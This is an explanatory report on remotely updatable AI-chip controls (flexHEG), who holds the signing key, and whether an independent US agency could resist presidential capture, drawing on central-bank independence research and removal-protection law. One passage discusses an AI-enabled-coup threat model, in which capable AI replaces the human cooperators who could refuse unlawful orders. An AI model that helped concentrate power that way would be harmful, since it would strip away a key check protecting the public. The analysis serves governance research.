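# Independent agencies and presidential control of AI chip update keys

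## What chip update authority is and what capturing it would mean

Update authority over AI chips is the legal power to decide which rules a chip enforces after its sale. AI chips are the specialised data-centre processors that companies use to train and run AI models. An ordinary AI chip runs any computation its owner gives it. Researchers have proposed chips that would block some computations, under rules that an outside authority could change remotely.

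A rule change would reach such a chip as a digitally signed file. The signer computes the signature from the file and a secret number, the signing key. The chip stores a matching public number, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them. The check gives the same result whether a lawful commission voted for the update or a thief copied the key. Update authority, a legal right, can therefore belong to one party while another has custody, which is physical possession of the signing key.

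An independent agency is a government body whose leaders are protected by statute from being dismissed at will by the head of government. Legislatures use such agencies for decisions they want to keep at some distance from party politics, such as setting interest rates. The question is whether such an agency could keep the signing key from a president determined to use it against domestic rivals. This matters now in the United States because Congress is close to passing a first law on chip security mechanisms, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

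### How a flexHEG chip works

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. The design is mainly meant to let rival states check each other's AI projects without handing over secrets.

A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and a second, smaller processor. If anyone tries to break in, a detection system wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the device uses to sign its reports. A stricter version also blows many microscopic fuses so that the AI chip can never run again. Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct system separate from everything else in the device so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

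The smaller processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can access and block the data and instructions passing in both directions. Its firmware (the low-level software built into a device) may contain a ruleset. One rule might forbid any training run above a certain amount of computation unless the model has passed a safety test.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how the ruleset would change over time. In their basic configuration the cycle runs as follows:

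1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores in the guarantee processor the public keys of the approvers, meaning the parties who must agree to any change.
2. The approvers settle on a new ruleset and sign it. The file itself states how long it remains valid, for example three months.
3. The chip's owner installs the file. The guarantee processor checks the signatures and afterwards refuses to go back to an older version.
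4. A clock inside the device counts down. If the owner has installed no newer update when the time runs out, the guarantee processor blocks the chip, or lets it run only under baseline rules, a minimum set of computations that the chip always permits.

An authority's control over a chip depends mainly on the expiry date of the chip's permission to run. The authority cannot rely on sending a "stop" order, because the owner controls which messages reach the device and can withhold that one. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that runs out. Whoever signs the updates therefore has to keep signing them, and if they refuse, the chip stops working when its current permission expires.

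Three months is only an example, and each update can lengthen or shorten the interval. Aarne and Petrie would start nearer one month, so that the approvers could fix early flaws quickly. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who originated the concept, proposed in a talk that rules should be changeable "every 10 minutes maybe", so that the mechanism could serve as an emergency response to an AI catastrophe (Dalrymple 2025, *flexHEG*).

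The update interval affects who decides whether to issue each update. A three-month cycle means four scheduled updates a year, with time between them for a meeting, a public notice and a lawsuit. A ten-minute cycle means more than 52,000 a year. No group of officials could vote on each one, so in practice whoever runs the signing machine would decide, under some standing instruction. An owner who learns that the next update will cut off its chips would also have only minutes to find a judge, rather than the weeks a three-month cycle allows.

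### Verification, rules and operating licences

An authority could use flexHEG chips in milder or harsher ways, and the danger to a domestic opponent varies a great deal among them.

Verification is the mildest form of chip control. A chip's owner proves a claim about its use to another party, such as that training a model took less than a stated amount of computation, without having to reveal anything else. As Aarne and Petrie describe it, the user always knows what the chip is verifying and can refuse. They argue that chips configured only for verification would hardly increase a government's ability to abuse its power. A government could still punish refusal by law and so learn a lot about a rival's business, but it would have to enforce that law with inspectors and courts, much as it does with tax audits.

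General rules go further, since the chip itself blocks whatever the rules forbid. Petrie and colleagues note that whoever sets them could "very cheaply exert great power" over how owners use the devices. Individual owners have some protection because the same ruleset binds everyone, so a rule that cripples an opponent's data centre will usually cripple a friend's as well. This protection is imperfect. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a coalition of states that votes to throttle one type of chip or model because one disfavoured state is its main user. A domestic equivalent would be a cap on a technique that only one company uses.

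An operating licence is a signed, time-limited permission for a particular device. Some licences would cover only risky actions, such as very large training runs. Others would cover any use, which Petrie and colleagues call "effectively a remote off-switch". This power is the one best suited to use against a domestic opponent, because the government could stop the opponent's machines by letting the licences expire, without seizing anything or sending anyone. The owner would then have to go to court to get them running again.

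There is still a case for licences, because they let an authority act on facts from outside the chip, such as a failed audit or evidence of smuggling. A guarantee processor can measure a computation but cannot detect its purpose. For example, a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them. But someone has to weigh the outside facts case by case, and a partisan official could do so dishonestly. Aarne and Petrie accept that device-specific licences would give a government "substantially more power over individual users".

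Location checks can also give someone the power to disable chips. Some designs would let a chip run only if it can exchange signals with a trusted landmark server nearby. If the signals identify the chip, the server's operator can shut that chip down by not answering. Anonymous signals would reduce that risk.

A licensing power has two limits as a weapon. First, it reaches the owner of the hardware, while a newspaper or an election campaign would more likely rent its computing from a cloud company. A president who wanted to hurt such a customer would have to threaten the cloud company, though a hint might be enough. Second, flexHEGs would govern only specialised high-end AI chips, so small-scale computing would carry on. An authority can also use licensing to favour a loyal company, by permitting it a training run that is denied to everyone else. This is harder to detect than a refusal. A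 licence holder can easily prove that it has a licence, but Petrie and colleagues point out that proving that nobody has received a certain kind of licence is technically much more difficult.

A statute might give an agency the power to make general rules for chips but not the power to license. The hardware would not enforce that limit if updates can tighten the rules, because the next update could introduce a licence requirement and its signature would be valid even if the statute forbade it. Aarne and Petrie discuss a variant in which rules could only become looser, and observe that nobody could then add discretionary mechanisms, such as licences, later.

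### What the designers concede about abuse

Petrie and colleagues write that a comprehensive regime for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to divide control among countries. Several major states would all have to sign every change to the rules, so no single government could turn the rules to its own political ends. A licence, however, could come from any one of those states, so disabling someone's chips would require all of them to refuse.

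Dalrymple's specification would also require every restriction to come from a disclosed policy, so that owners could trust that nobody has a secret way to shut down their chips. Updates should be able to limit future updates irreversibly, so that an authority could promise never to restrict certain things and be unable to break the promise. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this. Engineers would have to define a "kill switch" or "backdoor" precisely enough for firmware to recognise it, and get that firmware right the first time, since nobody could update it. Petrie and colleagues add that even if this worked, there would be little guarantee that the people in charge would choose to limit their own power.

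They suggest that the best way to keep to the spirit of the original idea is probably to use the chips for verification, without forced updates and perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners. That would remove most of the danger by removing update authority itself. But nobody could then force owners to install a security fix, and nobody could tighten the rules if new evidence showed that some kind of training was more dangerous than it had seemed. A government that takes the risks of AI seriously may well decide that it cannot accept this.

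Requiring approval from several states is no safeguard while a country governs its own chips alone and its government holds every key. On both accounts, that stage probably comes first. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that begins with American export controls and becomes international only later, and Dalrymple expects that the mechanism might start out as "unilateral or minilateral".

Several signers within one country may not be able to stand in for several countries. In a footnote about voting among states, Aarne and Petrie write that a state could divide its votes among independent representatives, but would have an incentive to force them to vote as a bloc. An independent agency is an attempt to prevent such pressure by law, and having five signers instead of one helps only to the extent that the president cannot make them sign together.

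As a fallback, both flexHEG papers argue that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology will impose oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs could make it more private and more transparent. This is a fair reply to someone who would expect cruder surveillance without flexHEGs, but it doesn't help decide which part of a government should hold the key.

### Law and products at the end of 2026

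American law does not yet provide for updatable rules. The closest bill is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that carrying out the bill would require $12 million in spending through 2031.

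Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists the bill among three chip measures under consideration for the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders could release the text within days. The best-known of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban the sale of certain Nvidia chips to China for at least 18 months and does not address control of chips after sale.

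*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses of the version that the committee passed in March, though the final text may differ. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require exported chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The term is broad enough to cover software, firmware, hardware and periodic audits at the customer's site. The Secretary must also finish assessing "enhanced" mechanisms within two years of enactment, and then has up to two more years to make them compulsory. When a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, a report goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

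All of this is verification, and it applies to chips that leave the country or change hands abroad. The clauses Rehman quotes do not cover a data centre in Virginia.

Products are at a similar stage. In December 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to monitor their chips across data centres. It could indicate which country a chip is in, but Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking.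 If Foster's account is right, engineering is no longer the obstacle to location checks. A full flexHEG is far more ambitious, and Petrie and colleagues expected that its physical security and verification protocols could take several years to develop.

If Congress later moved from checking chips' locations to updating their rules, the Commerce Department would be the natural choice to hold the new power, because it would already have written the standards, received the failure reports and dealt with the manufacturers. It is also the option least protected from presidential control, since the Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure. A president who wanted a particular update signed or licence refused could dismiss a reluctant Secretary and look for a willing one. An independent agency is worth considering for this reason.

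### Three grades of executive capture

Executive capture means that a president or prime minister gains the use of update authority for personal or partisan ends, lawfully or not. Whether an act counts as capture depends on its purpose. A president who gets the agency holding this authority to let a critic's licence lapse has captured it, even if every step was legal, but persuading the agency to tighten its rules after a serious accident is not capture. A president can also capture update authority without holding the signing key, if he can count on the people who hold it to use it as he wants.

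How well an institution resists depends on how far the head of government is prepared to go. It helps to separate three grades:

- Pressure within existing norms. The president complains in public, telephones the chair, and fills vacancies with sympathetic people as they arise, but accepts a refusal.
- Use of every lawful power. The president drops the customs of restraint and uses whatever statutes, the Constitution and the courts allow, including powers that no predecessor has used in this way.
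- Readiness to break the law. The president ignores a statute or a court order, threatens the signers, or sends armed officers to collect the key.

An institution that can withstand mild pressure may still fail under the most severe kind. For example, a central bank that ignores angry speeches from politicians may be unable to resist soldiers who enter its building.

The standard for a regulatory commission includes withstanding lawbreaking, though few civilian institutions could, because research suggests that AI could change how power is seized. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a would-be autocrat has always needed many people to cooperate, especially soldiers and officials, and that their ability to refuse has been an important check. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do the work of those people. The paper singles out exclusive access as one of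 the dangers, where a small group has far stronger AI than anyone who might oppose it.

Update authority could help produce that gap. Aarne and Petrie worry about an international case in which one state finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips, then disables everyone else's by refusing to sign their updates. A president with exempt government data centres and control of the civilian signing key would be in the same position toward the rest of the country. That advantage might be large enough to tempt someone to break the law openly. The key also removes the need for human cooperation at the last step, because a guarantee processor enforces any update with a valid signature, whereas an officer can disobey an unlawful order to close a data centre.

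### The example board

A single hypothetical agency makes the arguments easier to test. Suppose that Congress creates a board with update authority over AI chips in the United States, on these terms:

- It has five members, who serve staggered seven-year terms.
- The president may remove a member only for cause, meaning for reasons stated in the statute, such as neglect of duty.
- The board has custody of the signing key.
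- It issues an update every three months.

Suppose also that the president nominates members and the Senate confirms them, as is usual for American commissions, and that a majority of three can approve an update. A president who wants to misuse the key would then need three cooperative members, rather than the one cooperative Secretary needed if the Commerce Department held the key. The board would make sixteen scheduled decisions in a presidential term.

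If nobody leaves early, the staggered terms keep even a president who observes every norm from appointing a majority for at least a little under three years. With five seats and evenly spaced seven-year terms, one seat falls vacant about every 17 months. A new president therefore fills a third seat between 34 and 50 months after taking office, depending on where in the cycle the inauguration falls. Given a cooperative Senate, about six in seven presidents would appoint a majority before the end of a 48-month first term, and any president who served two full terms would appoint all five members.

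## Legal independence and actual independence

Staggered terms and a rule against dismissal at will give the example board legal independence, meaning insulation on paper. Whether a president gets to use the signing key depends on the board's actual independence, meaning its insulation in practice. An agency can have one kind of independence without much of the other. In 1971 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had some of the strongest legal protection in Washington, but it reportedly gave way to the president even though he didn't dismiss anyone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, has no removal protection in its statute, but for decades presidents acted as if it did.

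### What makes a body independent on paper

Lawyers usually define an independent agency as one whose heads the president cannot dismiss at will, a rule they call removal protection. The standard American wording allows dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, checked the statutes of 81 federal agencies and found explicit removal protection in only 23. The SEC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, were not among the 23.

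Datla and Revesz also looked for six other features:

- a fixed term of office
- several members instead of a single head
- a limit on how many members may belong to one party
- the right to go to court with the agency's own lawyers
- the right to send budget requests or testimony to Congress without White House clearance
- the power to decide cases in formal hearings

The agencies formed a continuum rather than two groups, from four with all seven features to thirteen with none. The Commerce Department, which would be the natural holder of update authority if Congress builds on its current chip bill, has none of the features.

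The Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an ordinary commission that enforces competition and consumer law, each have six of the seven, but not the same six.

| Feature | Federal Reserve Board | FTC | Example board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed terms | 14 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| Several members | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Party balance | No | Yes | Undecided |
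| Own lawyers | Yes | Yes, in most cases | Undecided |
| Way round White House clearance | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Formal hearings | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

The example board is nearly a copy of the FTC. It currently has three features, the same number as the Small Business Administration, and Congress would have to decide the rest.

Whether the board has its own lawyers could matter most in a crisis. Unless a statute provides otherwise, federal litigation is run by the Attorney General, whom the president can fire at will. If the board had no lawyers of its own and refused a presidential demand for an update, it would need the president's lawyers to defend the refusal in court. Agencies and government lawyers disagree even outside a crisis. Datla and Revesz cite research by Margaret Lemos, who found some conflict between the agency and the Solicitor General, the government's advocate before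 the Supreme Court, in about 27% of cases that depended on an agency's reading of a statute.

The president can also influence agencies less visibly, through their budgets. Most agencies submit their budget requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, which can cut the requests before Congress sees them. Some statutes require an agency to send Congress its original request as well, so that Congress can see any cuts. The Federal Reserve does not depend on annual appropriations. A chip board could also avoid them by charging chip owners a fee for each update, but it would then have a financial interest in issuing updates often.

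Party balance requirements protect independence less than one might expect. Daniel Ho's study of nine agencies found that members' party strongly predicted their votes, whichever party's president had appointed them, so a seat reserved for the opposition does tend to produce an opponent. But the rules for a five-member commission usually allow three members from one party, which is a majority. The two opposition members would know what the majority signed and could tell Congress or a judge. Even that check is uncertain, because seats reserved for the other party stay empty longer, as a president has little reason to fill them.

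The choice of chair is another weak point. On most commissions the president picks the chair and can demote them at will, without removing anyone from the commission. The chair usually controls the agenda and the staff, which on the example board would include the engineers who run the signing machine. The Federal Reserve's chair, by contrast, has a fixed four-year term in that post.

A simple count treats all these features as equal. Selin (2013), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, used a statistical model to weigh 50 features of 321 agencies and bureaus. The model gives each body two scores, one for limits on the choice and removal of its leaders and another for limits on political review of its decisions. Scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Federal Reserve Board scored 1.9 for its leaders and 3.8 for its decisions, while the White House drug policy office scored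 0.3 and −0.7. By these estimates, the Federal Reserve is twice as far above average in its freedom from budgetary and policy review as in the protection of its members. A chip board that copied only the Federal Reserve's rules on dismissal would omit its more unusual feature, the limits on political review.

### How long a president needs to appoint a majority

On a board with *n* seats and evenly staggered terms of *T* years, one seat falls vacant every *T*/*n* years. If a president needs to fill *k* seats for a majority, the *k*th vacancy occurs between (*k* − 1) × *T*/*n* and *k* × *T*/*n* years after the inauguration, depending on how recent the last vacancy before the inauguration was. The figures below assume that every member serves a full term and that the Senate confirms each nominee promptly.

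| Body | Seats and terms | One vacancy every | Vacancies in four years | Majority after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | 5 seats, 5 years | 12 months | 4 | 2 to 3 years |
| Example board and FTC | 5 seats, 7 years | about 17 months | 2 or, usually, 3 | 2.8 to 4.2 years |
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 seats, 14 years | 24 months | 2 | 6 to 8 years |

A president therefore fills two seats on the Federal Reserve Board in one term and needs most of a second term to fill four. On the example board, a president usually appoints a majority within one term. Congress could slow this by lengthening the terms. With five seats and ten-year terms, no president would fill a third scheduled vacancy within four years. A seven-member board would need terms of nearly 19 years to keep a president from appointing a majority within eight years.

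In practice, members leave early. Datla and Revesz cite a study of independent agencies between 1945 and 1970, which found that turnover was twice as fast in the year after a new president took office as it was later, and faster still when the presidency changed parties. By custom, SEC chairs give up both the chair and their seat, as Christopher Cox did on the day Barack Obama took office.

On the example board, the effect of an early departure depends on how much of the member's term is left. If a member whose term was about to end leaves a few months early, the president only fills that seat a few months sooner. If one of the members with the most time left resigns soon after the inauguration, the president fills that seat at once and reaches a majority at the second scheduled vacancy, 17 to 34 months into the presidential term. With two such resignations, the president reaches a majority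 at the first scheduled vacancy, within the first 17 months.

Officials at independent agencies sometimes leave under pressure. In 1960 President Eisenhower asked for the resignation of John Doerfer, the FCC's chairman, over his contacts with broadcasting executives. Doerfer denied any impropriety but resigned. Paul Volcker left the Federal Reserve in 1987 after clashes with members Ronald Reagan had appointed, and contemporary reports gave their ability to outvote him as one reason he left.

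Political polarisation may have made members less willing to leave early. A 2008 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis found that commissioners from the party out of power now serve most or all of their terms. The old turnover rates are therefore a poor forecast for a board that a hostile president badly wants to control. Members who understand the stakes might stay to deny him their seats, though threats could also drive them out.

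The president also needs three cooperative members, but need not have appointed them. Suppose the board has a party cap of three and the outgoing president's party holds three seats. The new president starts with up to two allies and needs only one vacancy among the other three seats. The cap is meant to protect the opposition, but it can shorten the new president's wait by leaving seats for that president's party before the term begins.

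Members who want a second term have a reason to please whoever will be president when their first term ends. Limiting members to one term would remove that incentive, although they could still hope for another job from the president.

### Delegation as a promise

Economists have a theory of why a government would choose to tie its own hands. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by sticking to a rule, because people anticipate its choices. Robert Barro and David Gordon put the case for inflation in a simple form in 1983. Suppose that a government wants to minimise

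½π² − *b*(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages and prices. The first part is the harm from inflation. The second is the benefit of a surprise, since the economy briefly booms when inflation exceeds expectations, and *b* measures how much the government values the boom.

Once wages are fixed, the government's best choice is π = *b*. Workers and firms can foresee this, so they expect *b* from the start. Inflation then surprises no one and produces no boom, but the country still suffers a loss of ½*b*². If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would be zero. A promise alone doesn't bind it, because after the wage bargains it would again prefer *b*.

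As a remedy, Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If that person puts a weight of 1 + *c* on the harm from inflation, inflation falls to π = *b*/(1 + *c*). Rogoff's own model also includes unexpected shocks to the economy, and in that model a banker who cares too much about inflation does too little to soften a recession.

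Update authority creates a similar problem of timing. Before companies fill their data centres with updatable chips, a government has good reason to promise never to use licences against opponents, since owners who doubt this will keep older chips, build abroad or lobby against the scheme. Once the chips are installed, the promise only limits what the government can do. Owners who foresee this will not believe the promise if it comes from a Secretary of Commerce whom the president can replace. It is more credible from people who care more about neutral treatment than about the president's fortunes.

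Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, compared regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors and set out two reasons for governments to delegate. The first is to make their commitments credible. The second, which may fit chips better, is political uncertainty, the fear that a coalition with other aims will take over and change the policy. Legislators who expect to be in opposition one day would want the signing key out of the next president's reach, even if they trusted the current one.

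The economist Bennett McCallum found a gap in the argument that a government can commit itself to low inflation by delegating to an independent central bank. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argues that a government that wants inflation enough to break its own promise should also want it enough to overrule the banker or change the law. If nothing binds the government, delegation only moves the problem from the inflation decision to the decision about who makes it. McCallum's *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* applies this to contracts between governments and central banks, such as one that would cut a governor's pay when inflation rose. The government would have to enforce the contract just when it wanted the inflation.

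The usual reply is that revoking a delegation is harder than breaking a promise. Congress has to repeal the statute in public, and opponents have time to organise. This partly answers McCallum, because a president tempted to revoke the delegation cannot do so alone. The reply is weakest when the president's party controls both houses of Congress, and it does not apply to a president who leaves the statute in place and fills the board with friends.

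Revoking a central bank's independence also hurts the government's own finances. Lenders who expect inflation demand higher interest on government bonds, and the currency falls. This reaction starts within hours, and nobody has to organise it. Bond markets would not react this way if an agency controlling chip updates lost its independence. If a licence refusal crippled one AI company, its share price would fall, but its competitors' share prices might rise, and some of their owners may be the president's friends. Investors in new data centres might become more cautious, and foreign customers might look for other suppliers, but these reactions would take years and would mostly hurt the industry.

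Other governments could impose a faster penalty only if the chips needed their signatures too. In a country that governs its chips alone, the board would depend on Congress, the courts and voters for most of the deterrence that a central bank gets from financial markets.

### What happened to central banks

Central banks are the best test of whether legal protection works, because there are many of them and researchers can compare their differing laws with later events. In an influential 1992 study, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries and counted how often each bank changed its governor. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, but frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti treated frequent turnover as a sign of actual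 dependence, since a governor who leaves whenever the government wishes is unlikely to defy it. Low turnover does not prove independence, however, because a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades.

A legal reform can also lead politicians to look for control elsewhere, which economists call the seesaw effect. SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers, explains in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* that after a law takes monetary policy away from a government, the government tries to get it back by choosing loyal governors. SUERF adds that many governments have dismissed governors before their terms ended.

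The newest evidence suggests that the effect is common. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge why governments had chosen each governor. They found that political motives have become more common since the 1980s, particularly after reforms meant to keep politics out. Political appointments were also associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results. This is a correlation, and governments that reform reluctantly may be the ones most determined to keep control. Even so, the pattern fits the incentives, because a government has more reason to choose an official carefully when the law makes that official hard to dismiss. The same would be true of the example board, where each appointment lasts seven years and three appointments are enough to control the key.

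Open pressure is less common than political appointment, at least as outside observers report it. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) searched regular country reports by two business research firms for signs that politicians were pressuring any of 118 central banks, and noted whether each bank was reportedly resisting or giving in. Between 2010 and 2018, about 10% of the banks faced pressure in an average year, including banks with strong legal independence. A later update, *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), found that about 39% had faced it at least once since 2010. If pressure fell on banks at random, a yearly rate of 10% would have reached about 61% of them in nine years. The lower figure means that the same banks come under pressure repeatedly.

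The reports can show only what becomes visible, so they miss a bank that does what the government wants without being asked. Binder's summary on the website Econbrowser quotes the economist James Forder, who observed in 1996 that a bank can be independent by statute while everyone accepts "that the government will have its wishes implemented". *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (2023) explains how this can happen, using a model of crisis bargaining in which populist politicians can often subdue a nominally independent bank without changing its legal status. A bank that expects to lose a fight has good reason to give in before one starts, and outsiders then see no conflict and no change to the statute. Similarly, a lack of open conflict at a chip board could mean that the board was independent or that it was giving in early.

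In the best-documented American case, Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chair, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Burns was a Republican and a friend, and Nixon neither dismissed him nor changed the law. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. They lasted 53 minutes on average, and 92% were with the chair. Nixon had 160 of them, compared with 6 for Bill Clinton over eight years.

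Many contacts are innocent, such as a president calling the chair for advice in a recession, so a raw correlation between contacts and inflation would prove little. Drechsel instead used a structural vector autoregression, a system of equations in which interest rates, prices, output and contacts each depend on past values of all four. He used it to look for moments when contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices rose together. He also assumed, based on the historical record, that pressure was the main cause of the surge in contacts in late 1971, when Nixon saw Burns 17 times in each of two successive quarters.

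By this estimate, ten extra contacts in one quarter lower interest rates by one percentage point at first and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises the price level by about 7% over a decade. An earlier version, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), put that figure at more than 8%. Output and employment did not increase.

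The numbers rest heavily on one historical episode, and 1971 was also the year Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold. Drechsel ran two checks. Treating 1971 as a general inflationary shock, without the data on contacts, produced a short-lived rise in prices. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s to the original analysis produced results close to the original ones. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the account of what happened does not depend on them. A body with six of the seven legal features, and terms twice as long as the example board's, appears to have given in to meetings and phone calls, a form of pressure within existing norms and so the mildest grade of executive capture.

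A president would be more tempted to pressure a chip board than Nixon was to pressure Burns. Nixon's pressure produced no lasting boom, whereas a rival's machines would stop the day their licence ran out. Interest rates are also public and affect everyone, so economists can dispute each decision. A decision to refuse one company a licence based on classified evidence would be much harder to check.

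President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, who holds that high interest rates cause inflation, went further and dismissed three central bank governors in under two years. He removed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019, Murat Uysal in November 2020, and Naci Ağbal in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the main interest rate by two percentage points. The lira fell sharply when the markets reopened. Under the next governor, the bank cut its rate from 19% to 14% by the end of 2021, although inflation was rising. The official annual inflation rate passed 85% in October 2022.

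Turkey is evidence against the view that market penalties will protect a central bank's independence, because the dismissals continued after the markets reacted. Erdoğan changed course in June 2023 and appointed a governor who raised rates steeply, but by then he had won another election. If a penalty that hits a government's currency within a day can take years to change its policy, the slower penalties for abusing chip updates would probably do little to restrain a president facing an election.

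Writing for Michigan State University in 2024, the political scientist Cristina Bodea acknowledges that governments sometimes fire central bankers unceremoniously, but argues that laws do restrain politicians. Even in authoritarian countries, legal protection for central banks has helped to reduce inflation and limited the banks' lending to the government. A limit on lending is easy to state in a statute, and outsiders can check the bank's accounts to see whether it has complied. This suggests that a chip statute would do best with similarly plain prohibitions, such as "No licence may be required to run a model already in use", which is easier to police than a duty to treat all owners fairly.

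### Regulators and the customs that protect them

A chip board would resemble a regulatory commission more than a central bank, but for regulators too, the law partly explains how independent they are in practice. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied regulatory agencies in Western Europe, using the appointment of their chief executives as a stand-in for actual independence from politics. Agencies with more legal independence had more actual independence. The general strength of the rule of law and the number of parties or institutions able to block a change also mattered. On that evidence, the same statute would protect a chip board better in some countries than in others.

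Having a non-partisan chief is an imperfect stand-in for actual independence, because an agency with such a chief can still obey the minister. But other research also finds that legal and actual independence are only loosely connected. Gilardi and Martino Maggetti report in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that legal independence does not always bring independence in practice, and that some regulators are independent in practice without being legally independent.

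In *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013), Harvard legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that removal protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency to operate independently. In his account, agencies are protected by conventions, unwritten rules that people in politics and law follow because they believe in them or because others would punish them for breaking them. The SEC's members have such a convention but no statutory removal protection. Some other agencies have the statutory protection but no convention, and presidents direct them without much resistance. Vermeule would let judges consider conventions when interpreting a statute but not enforce them directly, so conventions are weaker than law in court, though they can be stronger outside it.

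The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an example from within the executive branch. The Secretary of its department may overrule it, and its head can be dismissed at will. Datla and Revesz describe how its reputation as a watchdog nevertheless kept politicians at a distance. No Secretary overruled one of its drug approvals until 2011, when Kathleen Sebelius blocked over-the-counter sales of an emergency contraceptive to adolescents. The decision drew sharp public criticism, the kind of punishment that keeps a convention alive, but the criticism did not reverse it.

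Conventions can also decay quickly. No president had tried to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor until Donald Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, which led to Trump v. Cook. The investigation of Jerome Powell while he chaired the Federal Reserve also broke with custom. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a research organisation in Washington, observes that some agency leaders now openly question whether they are independent, whatever their statutes provide. Conventions depend on people expecting others to uphold them, so once agency heads stop claiming independence, a president who ignores it has less criticism to fear.

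*The Independent Agency Myth* (Devins and Lewis, 2023) argues that Republicans and Democrats are "fighting the wrong fight" over independent agencies. If Devins, Lewis and Vermeule are right, Congress could not create an independent chip board simply by copying the Federal Reserve's statute. The Federal Reserve has had more than a century to acquire defenders, including banks, bondholders and economists who follow its decisions closely. The FDA earned much of its standing by keeping thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market in the early 1960s. The example board would start without such a history. The companies it regulates would watch it most closely, and they might welcome a competitor losing its licence.

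The board could form habits of independence early by publishing every ruleset and each member's vote, logging all contacts with the White House, and refusing a president's request on some minor matter before an important one arises. Each scheduled update would be a chance to establish what people expect of the board. These habits could help against a president who still cares about custom, but one prepared to use every lawful power would ignore it, and the members would have to rely on their removal protection and on the judges who interpret it.

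## Removal protection from Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had rested on *Humphrey's Executor* since 1935. A president may now dismiss an FTC member at any time without a reason listed in the statute. The example board is nearly a copy of the FTC, so its removal protection would almost certainly fail in court.

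### The rule and its exception, 1926–1958

Impeachment by Congress is the only method the Constitution spells out for removing officials. Article II gives the president "the executive Power" and the duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Judges have disagreed for a century about what those phrases imply for the president's power to dismiss officials.

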